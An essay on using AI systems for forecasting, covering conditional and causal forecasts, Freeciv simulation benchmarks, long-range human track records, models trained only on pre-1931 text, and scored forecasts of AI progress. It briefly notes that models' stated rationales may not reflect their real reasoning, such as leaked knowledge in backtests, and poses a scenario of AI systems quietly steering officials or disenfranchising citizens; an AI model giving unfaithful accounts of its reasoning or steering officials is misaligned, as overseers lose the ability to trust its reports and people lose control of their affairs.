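Suppose a slump before the next election is 50% likely. The opposition wins 80% of the time in a slump and 20% of the time otherwise. A bad economy follows a slump 70% of the time and a good year 10% of the time, whoever wins. In 100 such elections, we would expect these results:

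| | Opposition wins | Bad economy follows | Opposition loses | Bad economy follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump (50 elections) | 40 | 28 | 10 | 7 |
| Good year (50 elections) | 10 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 29 | 50 | 11 |

A bad economy follows 29 of the 50 opposition wins (58%) and 11 of the 50 opposition defeats (22%). The winner has no effect on the economy, but a voter who read these percentages as causal would conclude that an opposition win more than doubles the risk of a bad economy.

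More accuracy wouldn't help, because 58% and 22% are already the best possible conditional forecasts. Conditional forecasts would match the causal answer if a coin toss chose the winner. Each side would then inherit a slump half the time, and the chance of a bad economy would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40% whichever side won.

The same problem affects forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which four leading models estimate the chance of various disasters. In September, their estimate for an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030 was 0.47%. Conditional on AI advancing faster over the next six months than each model had forecast, the estimate was 1.42 times as high, or about 0.67%. A regulator can't infer that slowing AI down would reduce the risk by a corresponding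 amount. Faster progress may come with fiercer competition and hastier testing, which a rule that slowed progress might not change.

### Forecasting many combinations

One proposed remedy is to compare elections held in similar economic conditions. In the table, a bad economy follows 28 of 40 opposition wins and 7 of 10 opposition defeats during slumps, which is 70% in both cases. In good years, the rate is 10% whether the opposition wins or loses. The winner's apparent effect disappears once a forecaster separates the slumps from the good years.

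Real elections have many more background conditions, such as wars, tariffs and interest rates. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations. Alexander writes that it would be crazy to ask people to forecast them all, but that an AI system could do it for slightly more money. At least one company already tries something similar, though he knows of no studies of how well it works.

The method depends on someone choosing the right conditions. If nobody lists the slump, listing nine unrelated conditions won't remove the illusion. Listing too many conditions can also hide a real effect. Suppose the opposition would damage the economy by raising taxes. A forecaster who compared only futures with equal taxes would find no effect, because the comparison leaves out the tax rise that causes the damage. Accuracy scores don't show which conditions belong on the list.

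The model's probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. If a model gives a 60% chance that a share will rise and a 50% chance that it won't, someone could sell it a bet on each outcome that pays $1 if it wins, collect $1.10 in total, and pay out only $1 whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used the largest guaranteed profit from such bets to measure inconsistency in forecasts about stock returns. They found substantial inconsistency, and more when the events had richer logical connections, as a thousand overlapping combinations would. Irrelevant details could make the inconsistency ten times worse.

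Splitting a question up doesn't reliably make the answer more accurate either. In *Latent Coherence* (2026), seven models estimated the probability of an event directly, and also estimated the component probabilities needed to calculate it. The calculated answer was closer to the truth than the direct estimate in only 39–49% of cases. The conditional probabilities were nearly exact for fully specified problems, but for qualitative problems, which include most policy questions, the typical error in each was about as large as the difference between 50% and 66%. A causal question may still need splitting up, since a direct answer can be accurate but answer a different question, but the result will include these errors.

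### Tests on conditional questions

FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all sell conditional forecasts. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the company's system forecasts both branches together to keep them consistent. In the election example, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the conditional forecasts of 58% and 22% must average to the overall chance of a bad economy, 40%. This consistency is easy to check, but forecasts can pass the check and still be wrong.

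Alexander wrote in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI forecasters on conditional questions about a year earlier. The models of the time did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they hadn't fully grasped the concept. Alexander had talked to people at the institute but gives no scores, and the institute doesn't appear to have published the test. The experts he consulted thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. They expect gradual improvement. A new benchmark should give a better measure within months.

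Real events provide few usable conditional questions, because a question can't be scored if its condition isn't met. Detecting a gap of 0.01 on the Brier score takes about 780 scored questions. If each question asks what will follow a policy that has a 10% chance of adoption, a study would have to start with about 7,800.

When forecasts are made for two alternative conditions, only the forecast for the condition that occurs can be checked. *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Grok projected economic and policy outcomes for 2025 under Kamala Harris and under Donald Trump. All three projected better outcomes under Harris. The events of 2025 could test only the Trump projections, not the projected difference between the candidates, which would have mattered to a voter. The models' agreement is weak evidence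 that they were right about that difference, since they may share the same biases.

Simulated worlds avoid this problem because researchers can run them again. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization* in which rival nations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. The researchers had the game's built-in players play eight games to turn 60 and wrote a report on each. They then continued each game 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a nation captures a city in 300 of a game's 1,000 continuations, the true probability is 30%, and a forecast of 50% has an error of (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04.

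In the conditional test, 24 models made a forecast, learned one true fact about what happened after turn 60, and forecast again. The correct second forecast was how often the event occurred in continuations where that fact was true. When the fact should have changed the forecast by more than five points, the models adjusted it in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they so often adjusted it by the wrong amount that their second forecasts were, on average, no better than their first. They did worst when the fact came from the same series of figures as the question.

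The average error after the update was 0.119, equivalent to missing by about 34 percentage points every time. A crude rule did better than every model, with an error of 0.064, or about 25 points. The rule was to ignore the new fact and answer with how often the same sort of event had happened in the other games.

This isn't clear evidence that the models are especially weak on conditional questions, because they also lost to the crude rule on ordinary Freeciv questions when very likely and very unlikely events were left out. The rule also had an advantage, since it used the results of other games. Lee and colleagues ran the models on their lowest reasoning settings where they could, so a specialised system might do much better. The models' failure to improve when given a true and relevant fact is more telling, because that test compares the models only with themselves.

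### Replaying a game with one change

Researchers can also use a saved game to answer causal questions. They can load turn 60, give one nation 500 gold, change nothing else and play on. Comparing many runs with and without the extra gold then shows its effect. IARPA proposed something similar for human forecasters in 2017, in its FOCUS programme, which used *Civilization* games. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tried it with AI in a shorter paper in June, also titled *ForecastBench-Sim*. They either added the gold or switched a nation's government to a republic, but describe the results as demonstrations.

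A larger study in October was discouraging. In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) made eleven kinds of change to saved Freeciv games, such as to a nation's treasury, its cities and its attitude to its neighbours. They also made placebo changes, which should have had little or no relevant effect. Most of the eleven models did predict the direction of the real effects better than chance.

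The models were poor at predicting the size of effects. Suppose a change gives a nation two extra cities and a model predicts five. The error is three cities, which is larger than the effect, so the model would have done better to predict no effect. On the study's scale, this prediction scores 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, while predicting no effect scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1. Nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3 in the main setting. Luck makes a perfect score unattainable, and Li and colleagues put the practical ceiling at 0.39. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.13 when given tools and a manual containing the game's rules and patterns from hundreds of other games.

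The models changed their forecasts as much after placebo changes as after real ones. They seem to respond to the mention of a change, whether or not the change matters. If AI forecasters behave the same way outside Freeciv, they will tend to exaggerate the effects of any policy a minister asks about, which would be a serious fault in a policy adviser, because a question about a policy always mentions the policy.

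Models did better when the change was one that scientists understand well. Lee and colleagues simulated epidemics in regions of 5,000 people and asked how many would catch the disease if a quarter, half or 90% of them received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers beat a rule that ignored the vaccine. Their average error was about three times as large at 25% coverage as at 90%, perhaps because it is easier to guess that vaccinating nearly everyone stops an epidemic than to work out how much partial coverage slows it. On the same epidemics without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat the standard textbook equations, which used only the numbers in the report. For questions like these, it may be better to have the AI run the equations than to ask for its judgment.

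Results from games may not apply to politics. Alexander defends the method by arguing that the real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, but the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting could be similar in both. Some evidence suggests that at least one weakness, setting the 75th percentile too low, appears in both games and real-world data. A quarter of outcomes should exceed a good forecaster's 75th percentile, the value she thinks there is a 75% chance of staying below. In Freeciv, 56% of outcomes exceeded the forecast 75th percentile at 150 turns ahead. In historical records of measles in the United States, 82% exceeded it at 20 weeks ahead.

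But that concerns ordinary forecasts, and Freeciv's players follow fixed rules. A company facing a new AI law will hire lawyers to find the loopholes, and may move its work abroad. Nobody has tested whether a model that can predict the effect of 500 gold in Freeciv can also predict how companies will respond to a law.

### Finding questions worth forecasting

Better conditional forecasts would be of little use if the conditions were unimportant. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find important ones. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules.

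Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their probability of extinction. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is high only if the answer is likely to change a forecaster's probability substantially. A question about an event that would triple her probability has little value if she thinks the event has a one-in-a-thousand chance.

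For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). The best one, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, had 6.34% of the maximum possible value, while no platform question had more than 0.28%.

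The platform questions were at a disadvantage because people wrote them about events that were interesting in themselves, not as clues about extinction. The ratings also measure how much eight people expected to change their minds, and nobody can check whether they actually do until questions start resolving in 2030.

The study's measure rates questions by how informative they are, regardless of how early they resolve, so a highly rated question may not be useful. By the time the highest-rated question resolves Yes, a great many people will have died. A weaker sign that appeared early enough to act on would help a decision-maker more.

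Precise resolution criteria also left out some relevant outcomes, as they usually do. One of the best questions is whether AI systems will take away people's power over their own affairs. It resolves Yes if, for example, AI systems in some country stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year. An AI system that quietly steered officials' decisions would meet neither condition, though many people who worry about AI would find it just as alarming.

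The interviews and question-writing took a lot of skilled labour, and McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models might do some of it. FutureSearch tried this on a small scale in 2026. One of its researchers wrote twelve broad questions about AI strategy, such as whether AI would lead to extreme concentration of power. Language models broke these into narrower questions and then into forecastable ones. The researcher picked the 36 most promising, and Anthropic's Claude Opus divided each into ten research tasks. AI agents researched five of the 36 and produced forecasts.

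Some of the proxies were good, but they missed much of what the original questions asked, as proxies usually do. For example, the models turned a question about whether countries would effectively monitor dangerous AI into one about whether the United States and China would set up a joint working group on verification by the end of 2027. Diplomats could easily set up a group that verifies nothing, and the two countries might monitor each other without one, using satellites and spies. The models also tended to set deadlines too early and to ask about outdated AI systems.

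The researcher gave the system 9 out of 10 for identifying important questions, but 6.5 for both finding forecastable proxies and forecasting from the evidence. A 5 meant that the task would need a lot of custom engineering. The scores suggest that choosing what to ask is no longer the hardest part, but they are one person's impressions of selected results, and they come from a company that sells the software and hoped for grants to continue the work.

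FutureSearch's broader proposal was for AI agents to divide up research, store what they had checked and reuse it for later questions. This would replace the tournament model, in which many forecasters separately research the same question. The agents would also spend much of their time on work that isn't forecasting, such as compiling data or studying influential people. Nobody has yet compared such a system with an ordinary AI forecaster given the same budget.

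### Forecasts without reasons

Even a well-chosen question can produce a useless answer if the answer is only a number. Suppose two forecasters each give a 30% chance that criminals will use an advanced AI model to shut down a hospital network next year. One expects thieves to steal the model from its developer, and the other expects the developer to release it for anyone to download. A government would respond to theft with better security and to a public release with rules on releases, but it couldn't tell from the 30% which response was needed.

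Reasons also help people combine forecasts. Suppose three advisers each start at 50% and move to 70%. If they all read the same report, 70% is a sensible combined forecast. If each relied on separate evidence, each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so all three together give odds of about 12.7 to 1, or 93%.

Tournaments give forecasters little incentive to explain themselves. Writing out an argument takes time away from the next question, and in a betting market it may help a rival. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) criticizes forecasts about AI for rarely being tied to specific decisions. Modern forecasting began as a way to make intelligence reports more useful, but the numbers now usually appear on their own. According to the paper, it is often more meaningful for forecasters to study a topic in depth and write a report that contains predictions.

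There is much less reason to leave explanations out of forecasts when AI systems make them, because the systems can write an explanation in seconds and don't compete for prizes unless someone sets them up to. The models behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the dashboard of disaster forecasts, each submit a short rationale and their key sources along with their probabilities. Readers can check those sources to see whether the evidence exists.

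It is harder to know whether a model's explanation is the real reason for its forecast. Models in backtests rarely mentioned the leaked knowledge they were evidently using. A model told to show its work may therefore give a plausible argument for an answer it reached in another way.

Readers can at least test the steps of the argument. In CivWorldBench, where the game records everything, Li and colleagues checked models' intermediate predictions and found errors that were not visible in the final answers. Outside a game, readers can check only the steps that are themselves claims about public events. If the 30% forecast for the hospital attack depends on a developer releasing its model by June, readers can check in June whether it did, even if the attack never happens.

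## Long-range track records: what can be learned before questions resolve

A team forecasting one-month questions gets twelve rounds of results a year. It can change its system in January, see in February whether the change helped, and try something else. With ten-year questions, it has to wait a decade for each round. Asking a thousand questions at once would make the round more informative but wouldn't shorten the wait, and a single war or financial crash could determine hundreds of the answers.

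Many of the questions that matter most, such as when AI will be able to do most human work, may take years to resolve. This is a serious objection to developing forecasting before other epistemic tools, because the main reason for doing so is that forecasts can be scored. In a footnote to its 2026 article, Forethought concedes that very long-run forecasts have a well-defined ground truth that is hard to access. A tool for making them could go subtly wrong without anyone noticing, just as a tool for philosophy could.

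Ordinary backtests don't help much in judging long-range forecasts, even without leakage. They can use only questions that resolved after the model's training data ends, and Paleka and colleagues found that this window is shrinking. Companies release models sooner after their training data ends and replace them sooner, so tests of the newest models have to use questions with shorter and shorter time horizons.

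### The human record

Old predictions, such as those made about the year 2000 long before it arrived, could help us assess long-range forecasting without waiting for new forecasts to resolve, but Muehlhauser (2019) learned little from studies of them. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he looked for existing studies on behalf of the funder now called Coefficient Giving and commissioned a new one.

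Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Others were clear but hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources had figures only for other years.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge, because being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50% sure but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. Without a simple baseline for comparison, such as extending the trend, it is also hard to tell whether forecasters were skilled or chose easy questions. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent studies had ever checked the results.

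Because of their faults, the old forecasts can't show whether people can forecast decades ahead. AI forecasters avoid most of these faults because they usually give a probability for a precisely worded question. The forecasts they make this year should at least be gradable in 2036.

Better evidence on human forecasters was published after Muehlhauser's review. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible secessions and border changes. Some forecasters specialised in the subject, and the others were well-educated generalists.

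The table gives their average Brier scores. The baseline is an imaginary forecaster who knew what share of the questions would resolve Yes in each period and forecast that percentage for every question in that period. Nobody could have known this in advance, so the baseline is hard to beat.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
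| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was half the baseline's. When they gave an event more than a 50% chance, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists, so they weren't just alarmists who happened to be right. On borders, the specialists did no better than anyone else, and the forecasters' advantage over the baseline fell from a third at five years to about an eighth at 25.

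Some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which many sceptics had doubted. But the evidence is thin, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. If we count each group and each period separately, nuclear questions resolved Yes ten times, five of them for Pakistan. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and they admit that the questions were easy and the period calm. However, the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and might have done better with more time.

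The 1997 group also estimated the chance of a nuclear war. On average, the nuclear specialists put it at 5% over ten years and the generalists at 13%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73. We can't determine from one run of history which of the two groups judged the risk correctly.

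### How AI forecasters do as the horizon grows

ForecastBench's longest scored forecasts cover less than two and a half years. The other evidence on AI forecasters also covers short periods, and some of it is discouraging.

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the task scored 56.4 on short horizons, compared with 48.9 for the general-purpose model GLM-5.3 (higher is better). On long horizons, however, GLM-5.3 led by 57.4 to 52.3. The best training for short-range forecasting may therefore not be the best for long-range forecasting.

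In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked 28 models to forecast quantities in Freeciv, such as a nation's treasury, by giving a range of possible values. More capable models made better forecasts at the shortest horizon but worse ones at the longest, with correlations between general ability and accuracy of +0.67 and −0.42. The pattern was the same for historical measles data from American states, with correlations of +0.64 at two weeks and −0.41 at twenty.

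Suppose measles cases have been doubling every two weeks. A weak model predicts a small rise, while a strong model extends the doubling, which works well for the next two weeks. But twenty weeks of doubling would multiply cases by about a thousand, and by then the epidemic has usually peaked and faded, so the strong model's forecast can be further off than the weak model's. When growth was steady rather than accelerating, stronger models did better even if a crash followed.

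Noting that growth might stop didn't always make a forecast accurate. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s, it noted that a currency reform could stabilise them but still followed the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

This can be true despite the earlier finding that models often set their 75th percentile too low in both Freeciv and the measles records. A few enormous overestimates can outweigh many modest underestimates in an average.

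The result doesn't mean that people should use weaker models for long-range questions. In most of these tests, the models were given only unlabelled numbers and couldn't search. When Merrill and colleagues identified the numbers as Covid-19 cases in a particular country, more capable models again did better than weaker ones, although a similar hint about hyperinflation made no difference. The forecasts of real events also covered at most four years, and Merrill and colleagues chose several of the data sets because growth had stopped.

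Still, the result is a reason to be wary of relying on the usual tests. When Merrill and colleagues converted the same Freeciv forecasts into yes-or-no probabilities and calculated their Brier scores, more capable models looked better, not worse. Asking whether the treasury will exceed 1,000 gold can't distinguish a forecaster who expects 500 from one who gives some chance to 5 million. Most tournaments rely heavily on yes-or-no questions like this, and many long-range questions about AI concern fast growth that may or may not continue.

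### Carrying lessons from months to decades

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposes a way to use short-range questions to help with long-range ones. AI systems can write and resolve huge numbers of questions about tomorrow's news, enough for a model to learn rules of thumb that nobody could put into words.

Medium-range questions, which resolve in one to twelve months, provide less data, but enough to compare methods. Developers could tell one copy of a model to argue from historical analogies and another to extend trends, check that each did so, and train later models to use whichever method worked better. Beyond a year, there would be no results to train on, so people would have to judge the model's reasoning, using what they had learned from medium-range questions about which arguments to trust.

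Finnveden wants people to be able to understand these lessons. Developers who learn that arguments from analogy usually fail can consider whether this should also hold for forecasts about 2040, but if they learn only that a certain 100,000-word prompt gives good results, they have no way to tell whether it would work for those forecasts too.

The assumption that methods that work over months also work over decades is untested, and there are good reasons to doubt it. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of the rule that things change more slowly than you think. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a similar reminder. Something that doubles every year grows by only 6% in a month, so a forecaster who assumes no change will be nearly right on one-month questions but wrong by a factor of about a thousand over ten years. Merrill and colleagues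 found the opposite mistake, in which extending a trend works well at first and very badly later. Neither assuming no change nor extending a trend is safe at every horizon, and scores on short-term questions won't show when to switch between them.

The best evidence for the assumption comes from Tetlock's nuclear specialists, who were more accurate than the generalists at both five and 25 years. But five years is much longer than anything Finnveden would use for practice, and the specialists were using knowledge of one subject, not a general method.

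AI could also make the gap harder to bridge. If a century of technological progress happened in five years, as Todd imagines, a three-year forecast might be as difficult as a sixty-year forecast is in ordinary times.

### Checking forecasts for consistency

Some forecasting errors can be found before the questions resolve. If a forecaster gives a war a 10% chance of starting by 2030 and an 8% chance of starting by 2040, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because a war that starts by 2030 has also started by 2040.

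A stricter check assumes that the risk stays constant. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in five years, its chance over ten years is 1 − 0.8² = 36%, and over 25 years it is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. Tetlock and colleagues compared their forecasters' answers with this rule. People who started at 10% or more mostly raised their estimates for longer periods by less than the rule implies. The nuclear specialists seemed to follow the rule most closely and were also the most accurate, which suggests that consistency and accuracy may go together. But specialists in general weren't significantly closer to the rule than other people (p = 0.31). Forecasters should also depart from the rule when they think the risk is likely to change, for example because they expect a country to give up its weapons programme in a few years.

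Consistency checks like these are quick and easy, and worth running on language models, which are often inconsistent. But a consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. For example, one person might put the chance of nuclear war at 1% a year and 63% over a century, while another might put it at 0.01% a year and 1% over a century. Both forecasts are consistent, but their estimates for next year differ by a factor of a hundred.

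Training a model to be consistent has the same weakness. In the war example, the model could lower its forecast for 2030 or raise its forecast for 2040. Either change would remove the contradiction, and the consistency check doesn't show which would be more accurate.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasters against other people's forecasts instead of the unknown outcome. Suppose two teams of superforecasters, who can't communicate, each estimate the chance of a nuclear war by 2100. The organisers also ask each team to predict the other's median forecast, and pay for accurate predictions. If a team expects the other to be careful and well informed, its best guess about the other's answer should be close to its own best guess about the truth. The organisers can score the predictions the same week, so the teams have a reason to work hard on a question they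 may not live to see resolved.

But the method rewards agreement with the other team, and the two teams can share a mistake. It also penalises unusual knowledge. A forecaster who has good private reasons to say 10% should predict 3% if she expects the other team to say 3%.

Reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts, is even less reliable for AI forecasters than for people. Two copies of the same model would predict each other almost perfectly, however wrong they both were. Models from different companies might do nearly as well, since they learn from much of the same text. A high reciprocal score between them would be little evidence that their forecasts for 2100 are accurate.

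*Hurdles of using forecasting* describes a variant in which forecasters predict what another group will say in a year's time. This rewards them for anticipating new evidence, but it still tests them against opinion and makes more work for the organisers.

### Early indicators

Forecasters can also predict earlier events that bear on a long-range question. If two nuclear powers let an arms treaty lapse in 2028, for example, a war between them by 2045 might become more likely. Forecasters could estimate the chance that the treaty will lapse and get their scores in 2028.

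Suppose two forecasters both give a 40% chance that the treaty will lapse, but one believes that war is three times as likely if it does, and the other believes that the treaty makes no difference. They will get the same score in 2028 because the indicator tests only how well they forecast the lapse. It doesn't test their beliefs about how the treaty affects the risk of war, which is what a diplomat would want to know.

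People with very different views about the distant future may also agree about the next few years. According to *Hurdles*, this seems to have happened in late 2021, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, published conversations with people who disagreed. The conversations didn't lead to a series of large bets, apparently because the pessimists had no strong views about what would happen soon.

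Indicators are still useful for updating a forecast, and McCaslin and colleagues' interviews were one way to find good ones. But if an indicator prompts a government to act and the predicted disaster doesn't happen, nobody can easily tell whether the warning was right.

### Models trained only on old text

The most promising substitute for waiting is to train models only on text from before a certain date, since researchers could score their forecasts for later decades immediately. Finnveden would like competent models whose training data omits the last 3, 30 or even 300 years. Training models this way should work better than telling a modern model to forget what it knows, which *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) also notes is unreliable.

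Several such models now exist. The best known is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English published before 1931. In September it was still one of the largest models of its kind. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which is about half the size of talkie and whose training text ends just before the First World War. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces similar models for Polish, also lists Ranke-4B, a family with several cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Several cutoffs are useful because researchers can take a method that worked from 1913 and try it again from 1946.

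The published tests of these models are very different from a forecasting tournament. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable the wording was under the model. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in models with old cutoffs, but not in a modern one. This suggests that the cutoffs mostly work, but it doesn't show how well the models forecast. A 1930 model may assign a low probability to a sentence about a satellite partly because the words are unfamiliar. Levine and colleagues call their test an early attempt and plan better ones.

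People can also ask a model directly about the future. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. Many sensible people in 1930 also doubted that there would be a second world war, and one wrong answer is weak evidence about a method.

It is difficult to keep later information out of a historical model's training data. Old books carry modern introductions and library stamps, and some documents have the wrong date. Some later information reached Talkie, including Franklin Roosevelt's presidency in 1936 and some facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. One such fact could reveal a great deal about the following decades. Finnveden points out that mistaking an old document for a new one is usually harmless, since the model only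 loses some training text. Developers can therefore discard anything doubtful, as long as they have enough text left.

Historical text is scarce, and much of it is of poor quality. Most of it comes from scanned pages. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, training on raw machine transcriptions gave models only 30% of the benefit of training on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

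Teaching the models to hold a conversation is another way modern influences can enter them. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues avoided much of the problem by building answers almost entirely from words in the original documents.

The resulting models are much weaker than current AI forecasters. On fairly easy school science questions, talkie got 56% right and TypewriterLM 43%, while a modern model with 4 billion parameters got 77%. Levine and colleagues planned to train a model at the level of GPT-3, a 2020 model, by the summer of 2026. They estimate that the surviving text could eventually be enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. If one of these models fails to foresee the 1940s, the forecasting method may be at fault, or the model may not be capable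 enough to use it.

More recent cutoffs would ease this problem, because far more digital text exists from 2010 than from 1930. Researchers, mostly interested in finance, have built families of models with a cutoff for every year from 2000 to 2024, but the largest has only 4 billion parameters, according to Luo and colleagues. Companies have little reason to spend heavily on a chatbot that is ten years out of date, so charitable money could make a real difference. Coefficient Giving and Anthropic have already supported talkie with funding and computing power.

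Even an excellent model of this kind could be tested on only one history. There have been nine full decades since 1930, and the developers know what happened in all of them, so the method that does best may work only for the twentieth century. They could reduce this risk by using some periods to choose methods and others to test them.

Such models could at least test the assumption that Finnveden's scheme depends on. Researchers could take a model whose training data ends in 2010, have it forecast events in 2011 and 2020 using several methods, and check whether the methods that do best over one year also do best over ten.

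## The record of forecasts about AI progress

Researchers can already score some multi-year forecasts about AI, because questions from 2022 have begun to resolve. Forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters more than AI experts. The errors were largest in mathematics, while forecasts of slow change in employment and economic growth have held up. These errors are a problem for the case for AI forecasting, because its supporters want better forecasts largely to improve decisions about AI. But people made nearly all the scored forecasts, and how well AI forecasters predict AI progress is mostly unknown.

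### Decisions that depend on timing

Suppose an AI company needs 18 months to build and test safeguards that stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. To decide when to start, it has to forecast when its models will be able to give that help. It needs more than the median date, because aiming to finish by then leaves an even chance of being late. To keep that chance to 5%, it has to finish much earlier.

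The median date in a forecast can be decades later than the date by which it gives a 5% chance. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar reports forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The AI experts' median date for an "advanced AI" was 2046, but they gave it a 5% chance of arriving by 2029. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and they gave a 5% chance by 2035. A cautious company that acted on the 5% date could have waited six years longer if it trusted the superforecasters rather than the experts. This kind of decision depends heavily on whether an early arrival has a 2% or a 10% chance.

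Other decisions depend on which capability comes first. If AI can find flaws in hospital software a year before it can reliably repair them, hospitals will need extra protection during that year. A forecaster who predicts that both capabilities will arrive two years later than they do still gets the order right, but a forecaster who is wrong about the timing of only one may get the order wrong.

Timing also affects whether a plan to race or to cooperate can work. Suppose two rival countries need three years to negotiate limits on AI and set up inspections. They have plenty of time if AI will match most professionals in 2047, but not if it will automate AI research in 2027. A country that plans to race has to forecast how long its lead will last once AI speeds up research, because racing gains it very little if its rival would catch up within weeks.

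### From chess to the 2022 tournament

Some early AI researchers were far too optimistic. *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous collection, includes a 1958 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within eight years. The archive collects only failed predictions, so it can't show how typical they were.

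The 352 AI researchers who forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones in a 2016 survey did better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events after ChatGPT appeared, when AI had begun to write school essays but still couldn't fold laundry. Overall, the forecasts looked "just right", though forecasts that are too early and too late can cancel out in an overall result.

The 2022 tournament ran for four months and ended on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 out of 172 questions that had resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of four of the AI questions.

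| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually removed.

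Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Their accuracy was also almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks. A government can't yet use these scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

### The expert panel and Todd's list

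The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has run regular surveys since 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel includes 339 experts, among them computer scientists and economists. It also surveys about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public.

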